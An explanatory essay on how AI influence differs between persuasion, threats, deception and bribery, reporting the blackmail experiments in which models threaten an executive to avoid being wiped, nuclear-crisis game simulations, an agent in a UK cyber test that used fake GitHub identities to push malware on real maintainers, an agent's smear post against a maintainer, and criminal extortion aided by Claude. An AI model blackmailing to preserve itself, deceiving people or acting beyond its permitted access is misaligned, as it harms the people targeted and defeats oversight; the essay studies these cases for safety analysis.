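# Soft and hard influence by AI: persuasion compared with threats and deception

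## What separates persuasion from coercion

Influence means getting someone to act by affecting their decision. An AI system uses soft influence when it changes what a person believes or wants, through argument or emotion, so that the person chooses the act. It uses hard influence when it gets the person to act against their will, most clearly by threatening them. Physical force, such as guards carrying a man out of a room, is not influence because the man has not decided to leave.

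Influence is neither good nor bad in itself. Cardiff University's 2024 post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* uses an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a passenger warns a driver about an obstacle. The passenger influences the driver, and nobody would object. Whether an influence is objectionable depends on how it works. It can affect a decision in only a few ways, by changing what a person believes about the options, how much they want what the options bring, or the drawbacks of choosing one of them.

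A persuader changes someone's beliefs, preferences or choices by giving reasons, framings or emotional appeals. Persuasion is rational when it relies on reasons and evidence that the target can inspect and reject. A deceiver also works on beliefs, but deliberately causes a false one in order to steer the target. A coercer threatens or imposes a penalty on the option that the target would otherwise take, leaving the target's opinion of the options themselves unchanged. In *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kiener distinguishes physical coercion, such as imprisoning someone, from volitional coercion, such as a robber's "Your money or your life". Only volitional coercion works through the target's decision, so only that type is influence in the sense used here.

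The word "deliberately" is hard to apply when the deceiver is a machine. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) review research on persuasion by large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They point out that the usual definitions of lying rest on belief and intention, and that philosophers and computer scientists disagree over whether such models have either. They therefore look at behaviour, and call deception strategic when a system that can give true output selectively gives misleading output where its instructions or rewards favour that. This excludes mere errors, such as getting a date wrong. The Cardiff post treats influence in general in a similar way. A video site's recommender system steers people toward longer viewing because its designers optimised it for engagement, so the influence is not accidental, whether or not we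 attribute intentions to the system.

### One vote and three ways to change it

An invented example shows how persuasion differs from coercion. A member of a housing cooperative has to vote on a maintenance contract. She values voting no at 5 and voting yes at 2 on her own scale, so left alone, she votes no. The contractor has instructed an AI system to get her to vote yes.

Suppose first that the system threatens her. If she votes no, it will send some of her private messages to the other members, a harm of 6 on the same scale. If she thinks the system will carry out the threat with probability *p*, voting no is now worth 5 − 6*p*, while voting yes is still worth 2. The threat works only if 5 − 6*p* is less than 2, so *p* must be above 0.5. At 0.7, voting no is worth 0.8 and she votes yes, but at 0.4 it is worth 2.6 and she still votes no. The larger the harm, the less she has to believe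 the threat (a harm of 12 would work at any probability above 0.25), but a harm of less than 3 could never change her vote, even if she were certain of it.

Whether the threat works depends on how likely the member thinks the system is to carry it out. The system can get her to say yes by bluffing, even if it has no messages and no means of sending them, but a threat it intends to carry out will fail if she takes it for a malfunction.

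Now suppose the system falsely tells her that the contractor's price is a fifth below any rival's. She believes it, so her valuation of voting yes rises to 7, and she votes yes. Finally, suppose the claim is true and the system sends her the rival quotes so that she can check it. Her valuation again rises to 7, and she votes yes. Someone who saw only her valuations and her vote could not tell the lie from the honest argument.

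One way to tell persuasion from coercion or deception is to ask whether the target would choose differently if the threat were withdrawn or the falsehood corrected.

| Route | Value of no | Value of yes | Vote | Vote after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 5 | 2 | No | – |
| Threat of a cost of 6, at probability 0.7 | 0.8 | 2 | Yes | No |
| False claim about the price | 5 | 7 | Yes | No |
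| True evidence about the price | 5 | 7 | Yes | Nothing to withdraw |

When the system withdraws the threat, voting no is worth 5 again and the member goes back to it. The member also goes back to voting no when someone corrects the lie, because the value of voting yes drops to 2. After honest persuasion there is nothing to withdraw, because the quotes stay the same even if the system is gone.

The test removes the threat or corrects the falsehood, and leaves in place everything else the member has learned. True evidence stays because there is nothing in it to correct. The member would have voted no if the system had never shown her the quotes, but the test does not remove the whole conversation, because then any influence that made a difference would count as removable.

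The test also gives a usable meaning to the phrase "against their will", which is unclear because a person who gives in to a threat still makes a choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Thomas Aquinas held that a threat of violence does not make the resulting act involuntary, and Thomas Hobbes that "covenants extorted by fear are valid". The member's frightened yes is against her will because she would not give it if the threat were gone, whether or not it is voluntary in their sense.

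When several influences are present, the test helps to identify which one determined the choice. If true evidence has already raised the value of yes to 7 and the system also threatens her, withdrawing the threat would not change her choice, because 7 is still more than 5. Kiener describes a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake but hands over the money out of pity for the robber. On most accounts this victim was not coerced, although the robber attempted coercion.

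The removal test can miss the selective use of facts, though. Suppose the system shows the member two genuine quotes from rivals and leaves out a third, cheaper one. None of its statements needs correcting, yet the missing quote might well change her answer back to no. Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation, by which they mean covert influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that nobody threatened or lied to the target, but weaker evidence that the persuasion was fair. The test is also of little help with emotional appeals, because it is often unclear what one would withdraw, and theories of manipulation differ over which appeals are objectionable.

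### Threats, offers and the trouble with bribes

Most recent work on coercion starts from a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of his account, one party coerces another if and only if six conditions hold: (1) the coercer aims to keep the target from doing something; (2) the coercer communicates a claim to the target; (3) the claim is that, if the target does the act, the coercer will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less desirable to the target than not doing it; (4) the target finds the claim credible; (5) the target does not do the act; and (6) part of the target's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

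In the cooperative, the act to be prevented is voting no, and the 0.5 threshold quantifies the credibility condition. The requirement that the coercer bring about the consequence is just as important, because it separates threats from warnings. If the system tells the member that rejecting the contract will delay the roof repairs by a year, and it plays no part in causing the delay, it is giving her information rather than threatening her. That information is evidence if it is true and deception if it is false.

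Nozick's last two conditions mean that coercion must succeed. On his account, the member who gives the threat a probability of 0.4 and votes no has faced only attempted coercion. Most philosophers apparently hold this view. Others, such as Grant Lamond, treat coercion as a technique, whether or not the target gives in. Nozick's reading suits questions about the target, such as whether her consent is valid or whether she deserves blame. Lamond's seems more useful for judging an AI system, because the system behaves the same way whether its threat works or fails, and the outcome may depend only on the target's mood that day.

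It is harder to say what makes a proposal a threat, because every threat and every ordinary offer has the form "I will do this if and only if you do that". The words "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company that sells a life-saving drug. Threats can be told apart from offers by comparing the proposal with a baseline, which Nozick described as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less would leave them worse off than this baseline. A passerby who keeps her purse can normally expect to stay unharmed, so the robber's proposal is a threat. A customer who refuses to pay for a holiday normally gets no holiday, so the travel agent's proposal is an offer. Some proposals, called "throffers", combine the two ("vote yes and I will pay you, vote no and I will expose you"). They count as threats under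 the same test because the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline.

This works well as long as everyone agrees on what is normal. Nozick's own counterexample is a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer if judged by what the slave can predict, but a threat if judged by how people ought to treat one another. An AI system could produce a mild version of the puzzle. The system in the cooperative might also handle repair requests, ignore the member's for months, and then propose to process them if she votes yes. That is better than she had come to expect, but she is entitled to have her requests processed however she votes.

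Nozick used whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers, so both the slave owner's proposal and the system's count as threats. Michael Gorr argued that if the recipient's preferences matter when the baselines diverge, they should matter in every case. But people would prefer free electricity, so on that view a utility company coerces every customer it threatens to cut off for not paying. Harry Frankfurt objected to using the expected course of events as a baseline. As the teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) summarises the objection, a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt's replacement is called the "subtraction baseline".

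Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book the encyclopedia treats as the current standard, defines coercion in moral terms. A proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than they *ought* to be, and it coerces only if they have no reasonable choice but to give in. This makes legitimate force hard to describe. As Kiener notes, a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot" looks just as coercive as a robber's demand, although only the robber does wrong. A plainer definition, on which coercion means changing someone's choice by threatening or imposing consequences they want to avoid, covers both cases and leaves whether the coercion is wrong as a separate question. It also handles blackmail more simply. Someone who threatens to report a crime unless the criminal pays is threatening to do something legitimate, so moralised accounts need an extra clause about improper linkage. The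 plainer definition requires only that the criminal wants to avoid disclosure and that the blackmailer makes it depend on the criminal's choice.

Bribery is not clearly persuasion or coercion. Suppose the system promises the member a payment worth 4 to her if she votes yes. If she trusts the promise completely, voting yes is now worth 6 to her and voting no is worth 5, so she takes the money. (She would need to give the promise a probability above 0.75 to prefer voting yes.) By Nozick's comparison this is an offer, because turning it down leaves her where she would have been without it, with a no vote worth 5. She has lost nothing and she accepts gladly, so it would be odd to say she acts against her will.

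But nobody has persuaded her of anything about the contract either. She still thinks it is a bad one, worth 2. The extra 4 comes from outside the contract, as the threatened 6 did, and if the system withdraws the payment, her vote goes back to no. So the removal test groups the bribe with the threat and the lie, while the baseline groups it with ordinary commerce. The baseline is incomplete here too, because it covers only the position of the person who receives the proposal. A bribe usually harms other people, in this case the rest of the cooperative, who end up with a bad contract.

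Some philosophers think offers can coerce. David Zimmerman's example is an employer who offers starvation wages to a destitute person on an island while preventing anyone from building a boat to leave. Joel Feinberg went further, calling it coercive for a millionaire to offer to pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother sleeps with him, even though he did nothing to cause her predicament. The Stanford entry suggests that the dispute "may be more verbal than substantive". That seems right for Zimmerman's case, because the ban on boats coerces the islander and the wage offer takes advantage of it. Feinberg's case is harder, because it depends on whether coercion is a matter of what the coercer does to someone's options or of how little choice the person feels they have. On the second view, a sufficiently tempting bribe is also coercion, which most people would find strange,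 so payment is best kept as its own category.

### Where "hard" and "soft" come from

The labels come from two fields outside AI research, which drew the line in different places.

One distinction between hard and soft influence comes from organisational psychology. Mullaney (2011) traces its history in a master's thesis, *Leader Influence Behavior from the Target's Perspective*. In 1980 Kipnis, Schmidt and a colleague asked 165 graduate business students to describe occasions on which they had got their way with someone at work. They sorted the answers into 370 tactics in 14 categories, turned these into a questionnaire, and used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers go together, to reduce them to eight tactics. In 1985 Kipnis and Schmidt classed assertiveness as hard, friendliness and ingratiation as soft, and reasoning and exchange as rational.

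Later researchers have disagreed about how to classify exchange, which means offering the other person something in return. They have placed it in all three categories, and one group argued that it can belong to any of them depending on the context. Bribery raises the same problem, though exchange in the office is a milder case.

It was also unclear at first what makes a tactic hard, but researchers increasingly explained it by how free the target is to refuse. Tepper and his colleagues rated tactics by how far they compel the target to comply without a chance to decline, and Bruins (1999) similarly defined hardness by how much freedom a tactic leaves the target to yield or resist. Mullaney then pooled the existing data on how subordinates perceive their bosses' tactics, compared several ways of grouping the tactics, and found that two groups fit best. The hard group contains pressure, coalitions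 (enlisting other people's support) and legitimating (citing one's authority to make the request). The soft group contains rational persuasion, consultation, ingratiation, inspirational and personal appeals, and exchange.

That is close to the distinction between soft and hard influence, but not the same. "Pressure" in these questionnaires includes threats, but also frequent checking and persistent reminders, which few people would call coercion. The twelve tactics that Mullaney defines do not include lying, so this research doesn't show where deception belongs. It also covers only people who work together and expect to continue doing so. Even bosses, who can threaten, mostly give reasons. In one study of 1,094 influence attempts, superiors used rational persuasion in 52% of their attempts to influence subordinates, and pressure in 22%.

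The other source is international relations. The political scientist Joseph Nye introduced "soft power" in a 1990 essay of that name (Nye 2013, *What China and Russia Don't Get About Soft Power*). He says one can get what one wants from others through coercion, payment or attraction. Elsewhere he groups persuasion with attraction, as ways of making others want what you want. Only these two are soft. *Soft Power and Higher Education* contrasts attraction with "coercion or payments", so bribery counts as hard power along with military force. The reason is presumably the same as with the cooperative. A country that pays an ally for its vote has not changed what the ally wants, so it has to keep paying.

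*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) offers a third arrangement, dividing influence into coercion, exploitation (taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances) and persuasion. It then divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation, and counts deception as a form of manipulation. Jones and Bergen largely follow this scheme. Under it, a lie is a kind of persuasion because the target can in principle resist it, whereas many other accounts group lies with threats. The removal test supports grouping them with threats, though one test hardly settles the question.

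### Two claims about soft influence

People who worry about AI persuasion tend to claim that soft influence is harder to detect than hard influence.

Under Nozick's conditions, a threat must reach its target and the target must believe it, so a threat cannot work unnoticed. Persuasion does not have to be noticed to work. El-Sayed and colleagues describe coercion as overt and manipulation as covert, and they add that long conversations with an AI system allow persuasion to proceed in small, sometimes unnoticeable steps. But being noticeable does not distinguish coercion from every other kind of influence. Rational persuasion, as Jones and Bergen define it, is transparent, and many less honourable tactics are also hard to miss, such as the nagging and guilt trips mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*.

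The workplace studies that Mullaney reviews give a further reason for caution. Xin and Tsui (1996) had both sides of the same working relationship report on influence tactics, and for five of the six tactics the influencers reported more use than their targets had perceived. So people do miss attempts to influence them. But when Blickle (2003) measured how well the two sides' reports agreed, the correlation was about as low for pressure (0.17) as for rational persuasion (0.18), where 1 would be perfect agreement. Office pressure is much milder than blackmail, so these figures do not refute the claim, but they do suggest that hard tactics stand out less than one might expect when they are mild.

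The other claim is that AI may become better at soft influence than any human. Superhuman persuasion, in this sense, means ability clearly beyond that of the best human persuaders. This worry applies more naturally to persuasion than to threats, because the force of a threat depends on the harm behind it and on how far the target believes in it. In the cooperative, a threatened cost of 2 does not give the member enough reason to vote yes, however eloquent the system is, unless it can convince the member that the cost is really larger. A persuader does not need the power to harm anyone, and its results depend much more on skill.

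Jones and Bergen list reasons why language models might be unusually persuasive. The models are trained on far more text than anyone could read, including obscure facts and rare versions of other people's views. They can fit each message to its reader. Developers can reward them directly for changing minds, much as they train programs to play Go better than the programmers do. Developers can also collect feedback from huge numbers of conversations. And the models do not face the social and emotional consequences that discourage most people from arguing for something false or shameful.

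Advertisers, campaigners and governments have been refining persuasion for a long time, and the best human messages may already be about as persuasive as messages can be. Rival AI systems arguing opposite sides might also cancel out each other's influence. In 2024, Jones and Bergen thought it unclear whether language models could write significantly more persuasive messages than people do.

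## Threats by AI models in simulations

The clearest examples of AI systems threatening people come from simulations in which researchers give a language model a goal, an obstacle, and a way to pressure someone into removing the obstacle. The best-known study of this kind is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

### The blackmail experiment

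The researchers gave each model the job of reading and answering email at a fictional company, with no instruction to threaten anyone. In one version, its standing goal was to serve American interests. The model learned from the emails that new leaders had chosen a different direction, that an executive called Kyle Johnson would wipe it at 5 p.m. that day, and that Johnson was having an affair. The chief executive had approved the wipe, and a colleague had already argued against it and failed.

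One Claude model wrote to Johnson that if he went ahead with the wipe, people including the board would receive "detailed documentation of your extramarital activities". According to VentureBeat, the email continued: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

Most of the other models the researchers tested behaved similarly. Fortune (2025) gives blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates come from a text-only version of the test. A program scored each run by checking the addresses on the model's emails and searching the text for threatening words, so the rates measure how often models sent threats. Newer models have since succeeded all five.

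The models' written reasoning suggests that they understood what they were doing. One noted that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" but went ahead because a wipe would end its ability to pursue its goal. The researchers had told GPT-4.5 that its reasoning was private. It wrote that it had to "persuade Kyle Johnson to postpone or stop the wipe", and that the best move was to use his personal information as leverage. A legal commentary by LawAI treats passages like this as the equivalent of a guilty mind, though it does not attribute "true" intentions to the models.

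However, "persuade" is the wrong word for what GPT-4.5 did. Its email only threatened Johnson with consequences if he went ahead with the wipe, and gave him no reason to think the wipe was a mistake.

The emails in the experiment made persuasion look hopeless, so the results don't show that models prefer threats to persuasion. In the same scenario, a model that Anthropic later retrained considered "legitimate persuasion" and noted that the colleague had already tried it.

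### What would make Johnson believe it

The damaging fact in the email was true, and Johnson could see that the model had access to it. The demand was specific, and he could meet it within hours. Carrying out the threat required only an email account, which the model was already using to write to him. Doing so could hardly leave the model worse off, because the company was about to wipe it anyway.

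The threat also had a weakness that a human blackmailer's would not have. The model could not send anything after the 5 p.m. wipe, so it had to expose Johnson before then. If he cut off its email access at noon, the model could no longer carry out the threat, whereas a human blackmailer locked out of the building could still reveal the secret.

Johnson would also have to believe the second half of the email, the promise to keep quiet if he complied. Suppose exposure would cost him *h* and cancelling the wipe would cost him *c*. He thinks the model will expose him with probability *p* if he refuses, and with probability *q* even if he gives in. Refusing then has an expected cost of *ph*, and giving in has an expected cost of *c* + *qh*. He does better by giving in only if

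(*p* − *q*)*h* > *c*.

In the housing cooperative, where *h* was 6 and *c* was 3, the threshold for *p* was 0.5 on the assumption that the member trusted the system to keep its promise (*q* = 0). If she thinks there is a 0.3 chance that it will leak her messages even if she complies, *p* has to be above 0.8. So a system's threat is weaker if the system seems erratic or likely to make another demand. This matters particularly for AI blackmail, because the recipient of such an email may well suspect a malfunction or a hacker, and would not trust either to keep a promise.

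### Why Claude's rates fell

Anthropic has since reported much lower rates for its models in research posts and in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's tests and risks. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the company's tests of this kind.

Their post considers three explanations for the original behaviour. Anthropic's training in good conduct might have rewarded it by accident, it might have spread from training for other skills, or the safety training might have had a gap. They favour the gap. Nearly all of the safety examples used to train the Claude 4 models were chats with a user, and hardly any showed a model acting on its own with tools such as email. In an unfamiliar situation, the model reverted to what it had learned from the text used in its initial training. That text included a lot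 of science fiction about badly behaved AIs, and the model seems to have treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and continued it.

Some evidence supports this. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

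The obvious remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which a model declined a similar temptation, worked poorly. It lowered the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the model reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. In a separate experiment that measured only blackmail, training on fictional stories and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, lowered the rate from 65% to 19%.

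The result with the advice conversations is the most reassuring, because they look nothing like the test. A model can also score well because it was trained on similar scenarios. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the blackmail scenario, and its blackmail rate fell close to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. A low blackmail rate is therefore weak evidence about how a model behaves outside that scenario. The experiment also became famous, so later models' training data may include descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose initial training ended before the study came out.

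All these figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and the post says a score of 0% does not guarantee safety in other situations. The methods might also work less well on larger models, since most of the experiments used small and medium-sized ones.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for failures in 14 newer models from six developers. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into a vote. This time the threat was the user's idea, and the model supplied the damaging fact. Teaching a model not to blackmail people for its own survival may not stop it from helping a user blackmail someone. But this was a single run from a deliberate search for failures, so it shows only that such help is possible.

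### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

The blackmail experiment measured whether the model sent the threat. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the target of a threat could respond. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games, with 329 turns in total.

Each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. They then chose a public signal of their intentions and an actual move, which could differ from the signal. The moves came from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender through diplomatic protest and conventional war to all-out nuclear attack. Both players moved at the same time, and afterwards each could see how well the other's recent signals had matched its moves. A player could therefore earn a reputation for bluffing or for keeping its word.

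At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Payne also counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". GPT-5.2 made 241 of them and Claude made 34.

The threats mostly failed. The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of the 285 threats (27%). Opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear moves, and less often after the actual use of tactical nuclear weapons (18% in the paper's main text, 14% in an appendix that counts only 28 such turns).

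Even 27% probably overstates how well the threats worked, because some opponents would have de-escalated without being threatened. An opponent also counted as de-escalating if it chose a less violent move, even if it conceded nothing. Eight of the 30 options were concessions or withdrawals, and no model chose any of them in any game. The most accommodating move any model made was to return its forces to their positions before the crisis.

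The game's rules partly explain this. The side that made the more aggressive move gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a large enough lead won the game. According to the scenario descriptions, backing down would also lose allies or encourage rivals. In the terms used for Johnson, *c* was very high, so giving in might not have been worthwhile even if the threat was fully credible. A player whose only aim was to avoid nuclear war would have had different incentives.

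Payne interprets the games using the work of Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy in the 1960s. Schelling argued that to make a threat credible, a threatener with weapons must also communicate resolve and limit its own freedom to back out. GPT-5.2's record fits this argument well. In games without a deadline, it issued many threats and then made moves too mild to back them up, so opponents expected it to hold back. It lost all four of these games against other models, despite having the larger share of nuclear power.

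GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline after which the losing side could not recover, winning six of eight. In one of them, Gemini had repeatedly seen GPT-5.2 signal stronger action than it took, and concluded that its nuclear warnings were a bluff. GPT-5.2 then chose a large campaign of nuclear strikes, which the simulation's random-accident rule escalated to all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's threat was sincere, but it failed because Gemini did not believe it.

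Credible threats did not keep the peace either. When Claude played against a copy of itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, yet they were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game was over by the seventh. One side judged the other's threat credible but reasoned that backing down would be worse, because every rival would learn that pressure worked.

### How much the simulations can tell us

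Fortune (2025) called an earlier version of the blackmail experiment, from the launch of Claude Opus 4, "highly contrived" and said that the model had been denied ethical options. The test was contrived in that the researchers built the scenario to produce a conflict, so a blackmail rate of 96% does not predict how often models would blackmail people in ordinary offices. Lynch and colleagues make a similar point about their newer scenarios, which they call early warning signs rather than real incidents. They also warn against ranking models by their rates, because a low rate may only mean that the researchers did not find the version of the scenario that would trigger the behavior in that model. The Decoder notes that the original scenarios were tailored to Anthropic's models.

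The complaint about missing options is weaker, because the model could always have accepted the wipe. Kutasov and colleagues quote the reasoning of a retrained model that considered five options, including raising concerns with management, and chose to comply. The scenario was a test because no ethical option was likely to save the model.

Another objection is that the models were only playing a part. Anthropic largely concedes this in its explanation that Claude continued a dramatic story. But a model playing a part in a real office could still send a threatening email to a real person. The objection is reassuring only if models can reliably distinguish fiction from a real office, and the effect of changing the AI's name suggests that small cues can alter how they behave.

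Models may also suspect that they are being tested. In one of the 2026 scenarios, about sabotaging an AI laboratory's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so voicing suspicion made little visible difference, though the numbers are small. Suspicion might make a model behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nothing seems to be at stake. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model voiced no suspicion, but they admit that this cannot rule out suspicion it did not express.

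Payne faces a similar objection, because he modelled his two states on the United States and the Soviet Union, which may have prompted the models to act out the Cold War. He replies that the three models behaved very differently under identical instructions, and that each kept its own style whichever side it played. This is a good answer to the objection that the setting dictated their behaviour, but it does not address the rules, which rewarded every model for escalating. Payne also says that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

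The models in these studies did not threaten any real people. Johnson is a character in invented emails, and Payne's leaders were language models, which may lack the fear that makes people give in to threats. On Nozick's account, the blackmail runs show attempted coercion at most, because no real person could believe the threat or act on it. A real executive might cancel the wipe, but he might also call the IT department, confess to his wife, or not take the threat seriously.

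A little evidence suggests that people could take a machine's threat more seriously than a human's. Payne cites experimental work suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they leave humans less control, which fits Schelling's point about limiting one's freedom to back out. We don't know whether this carries over from nuclear strategy to an email about an affair. It would be harder to test in a laboratory than persuasion is, because researchers can ethically pay volunteers to read an argument and then ask whether they have changed their minds, but can't ethically blackmail them with their own secrets.

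## AI agents that put pressure on real people

Outside simulations, the best-documented cases of AI agents pressuring people come from open-source software. In open-source projects, programmers publish code that anyone can use, and a maintainer decides which outside changes to accept. An agent here means a language model that acts on its own over many steps. In two incidents in 2026, an agent tried to get its code accepted despite people's objections. In a third case, from 2025, a criminal made threats himself and used a model to help.

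### False identities on GitHub

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with restricted access, took 17 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

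Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. After failing to solve the exercise by permitted means, the agent came to believe that the simulated network used software from a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The project's developers had nothing to do with the test. The agent looked up the maintainers and submitted a harmful change disguised as an ordinary fix.

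The first person to object was Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to help with after more than 20 internship rejections. He told Reuters that he had posted a public warning about hidden malware in the change (Carrier Management, 2026). The agent insisted that the change was harmless and replied, "I don't think your warning is fair" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It then used a second account, in the name of a German engineer called Lena Brandt, to agree that the code was clean and press the maintainer to accept it.

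The agent also publicly claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake while it swapped one harmful version for another, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* reports that the agent sent deceptive messages directly to people and signed one report in Danish to seem more convincing to a Danish-speaking maintainer. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons", and AISI found no resulting harm.

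Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to do so. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly believed there was no permitted way to solve the exercise. AISI thinks this mistake made the agent more likely to misbehave but doesn't fully explain the behavior, because the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

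### Whether the agent knew its targets were real

iTnews quotes a passage in which the agent reasoned that it was probably "actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real", but it still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

In a follow-up experiment published in October, AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done so far and let it continue. In some versions, the researchers edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that this did not lower the rate of attacks. The model would agree that an attack would be harmful and then attack anyway. It also mistook real targets for simulated ones, but never the reverse. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning biased towards a conclusion that lets the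 model continue.

This is good evidence that telling the model about real victims did not stop it, but weaker evidence about what the model believed. Presumably no real person was at risk in the replays, so a model that dismissed the edited summary as part of a test would have been right, even though it was ignoring the evidence it was given.

Demir would have received the same messages whatever the agent believed about him. The messages also count as deception under Jones and Bergen's behavioural definition, because the agent made misleading statements when doing so served its task.

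### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. Shambaugh closed the proposal because Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions and he had set this task aside for beginners to practice on. The agent responded with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

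The agent's post ran to about 1,100 words. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes it as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. He estimates, without an actual count, that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link to the agent's blog rather than to his own account or the full discussion. Some of those commenters may have thought only that a project should accept good code from anyone. The agent later published an apology but left the original post online.

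The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously about a week after the attack. They described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and said they had not ordered the post or read it before it went up. When the agent told them about comments on its work, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After it reported the angry reaction to the post, they told it to "act more professional" but kept it running for six more days.

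The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but also "Don't be an asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" had first appeared or changed.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% probability that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. Part of his evidence is that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This makes it unlikely that a person was doing all the work by hand, but it doesn't show that the attack was the agent's idea. The operator could have sent it a message at any time, and nobody outside has seen a log of those messages.

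Shambaugh argues that whether a human directed the attack matters less than people think, since an agent that will smear someone on request is as worrying as one that does so unprompted. He is probably right as far as the person attacked is concerned. But the case is often cited as an example of an AI choosing to pressure someone, and for that purpose a one-in-five chance that a human directed it is large. Even if the operator's account is true, the operator had given the agent a combative personality and told it to answer critics however it liked.

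### Extortion with a model's help

A human was clearly responsible for the extortion described in Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025. A criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal then threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000.

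Claude helped decide which data to take, analysed the victims' financial records to work out how much to ask for, and wrote alarming ransom notes tailored to each victim. As with the blackmailed executive, a victim does better by paying only if (*p* − *q*)*h* > *c*, so an extortionist wants the largest payment *c* that satisfies this. Financial records help him estimate that amount, and a frightening note may raise the victim's estimates of *h*, the harm of exposure, and *p*, the chance of exposure after a refusal.

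The threat depended on the stolen files, however well Claude wrote the notes. Because a human decided to extort money, we can learn from the case how useful a model can be to a blackmailer, but little about whether a model would choose blackmail on its own.

### How the tactics combine

Few of these acts were purely one kind of influence.

| Act | Threat | Deception | Social pressure | Argument |
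|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguising harmful code as a repair | No | Yes | No | No |
| Disputing Demir's warning in public | No | Yes | Yes | In form only |
| Using "Lena Brandt" to vouch for the code | No | Yes | Yes | In form only |
| Publishing the attack on Shambaugh | Not an explicit one | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Demanding money for stolen data | Yes | Not needed | No | No |

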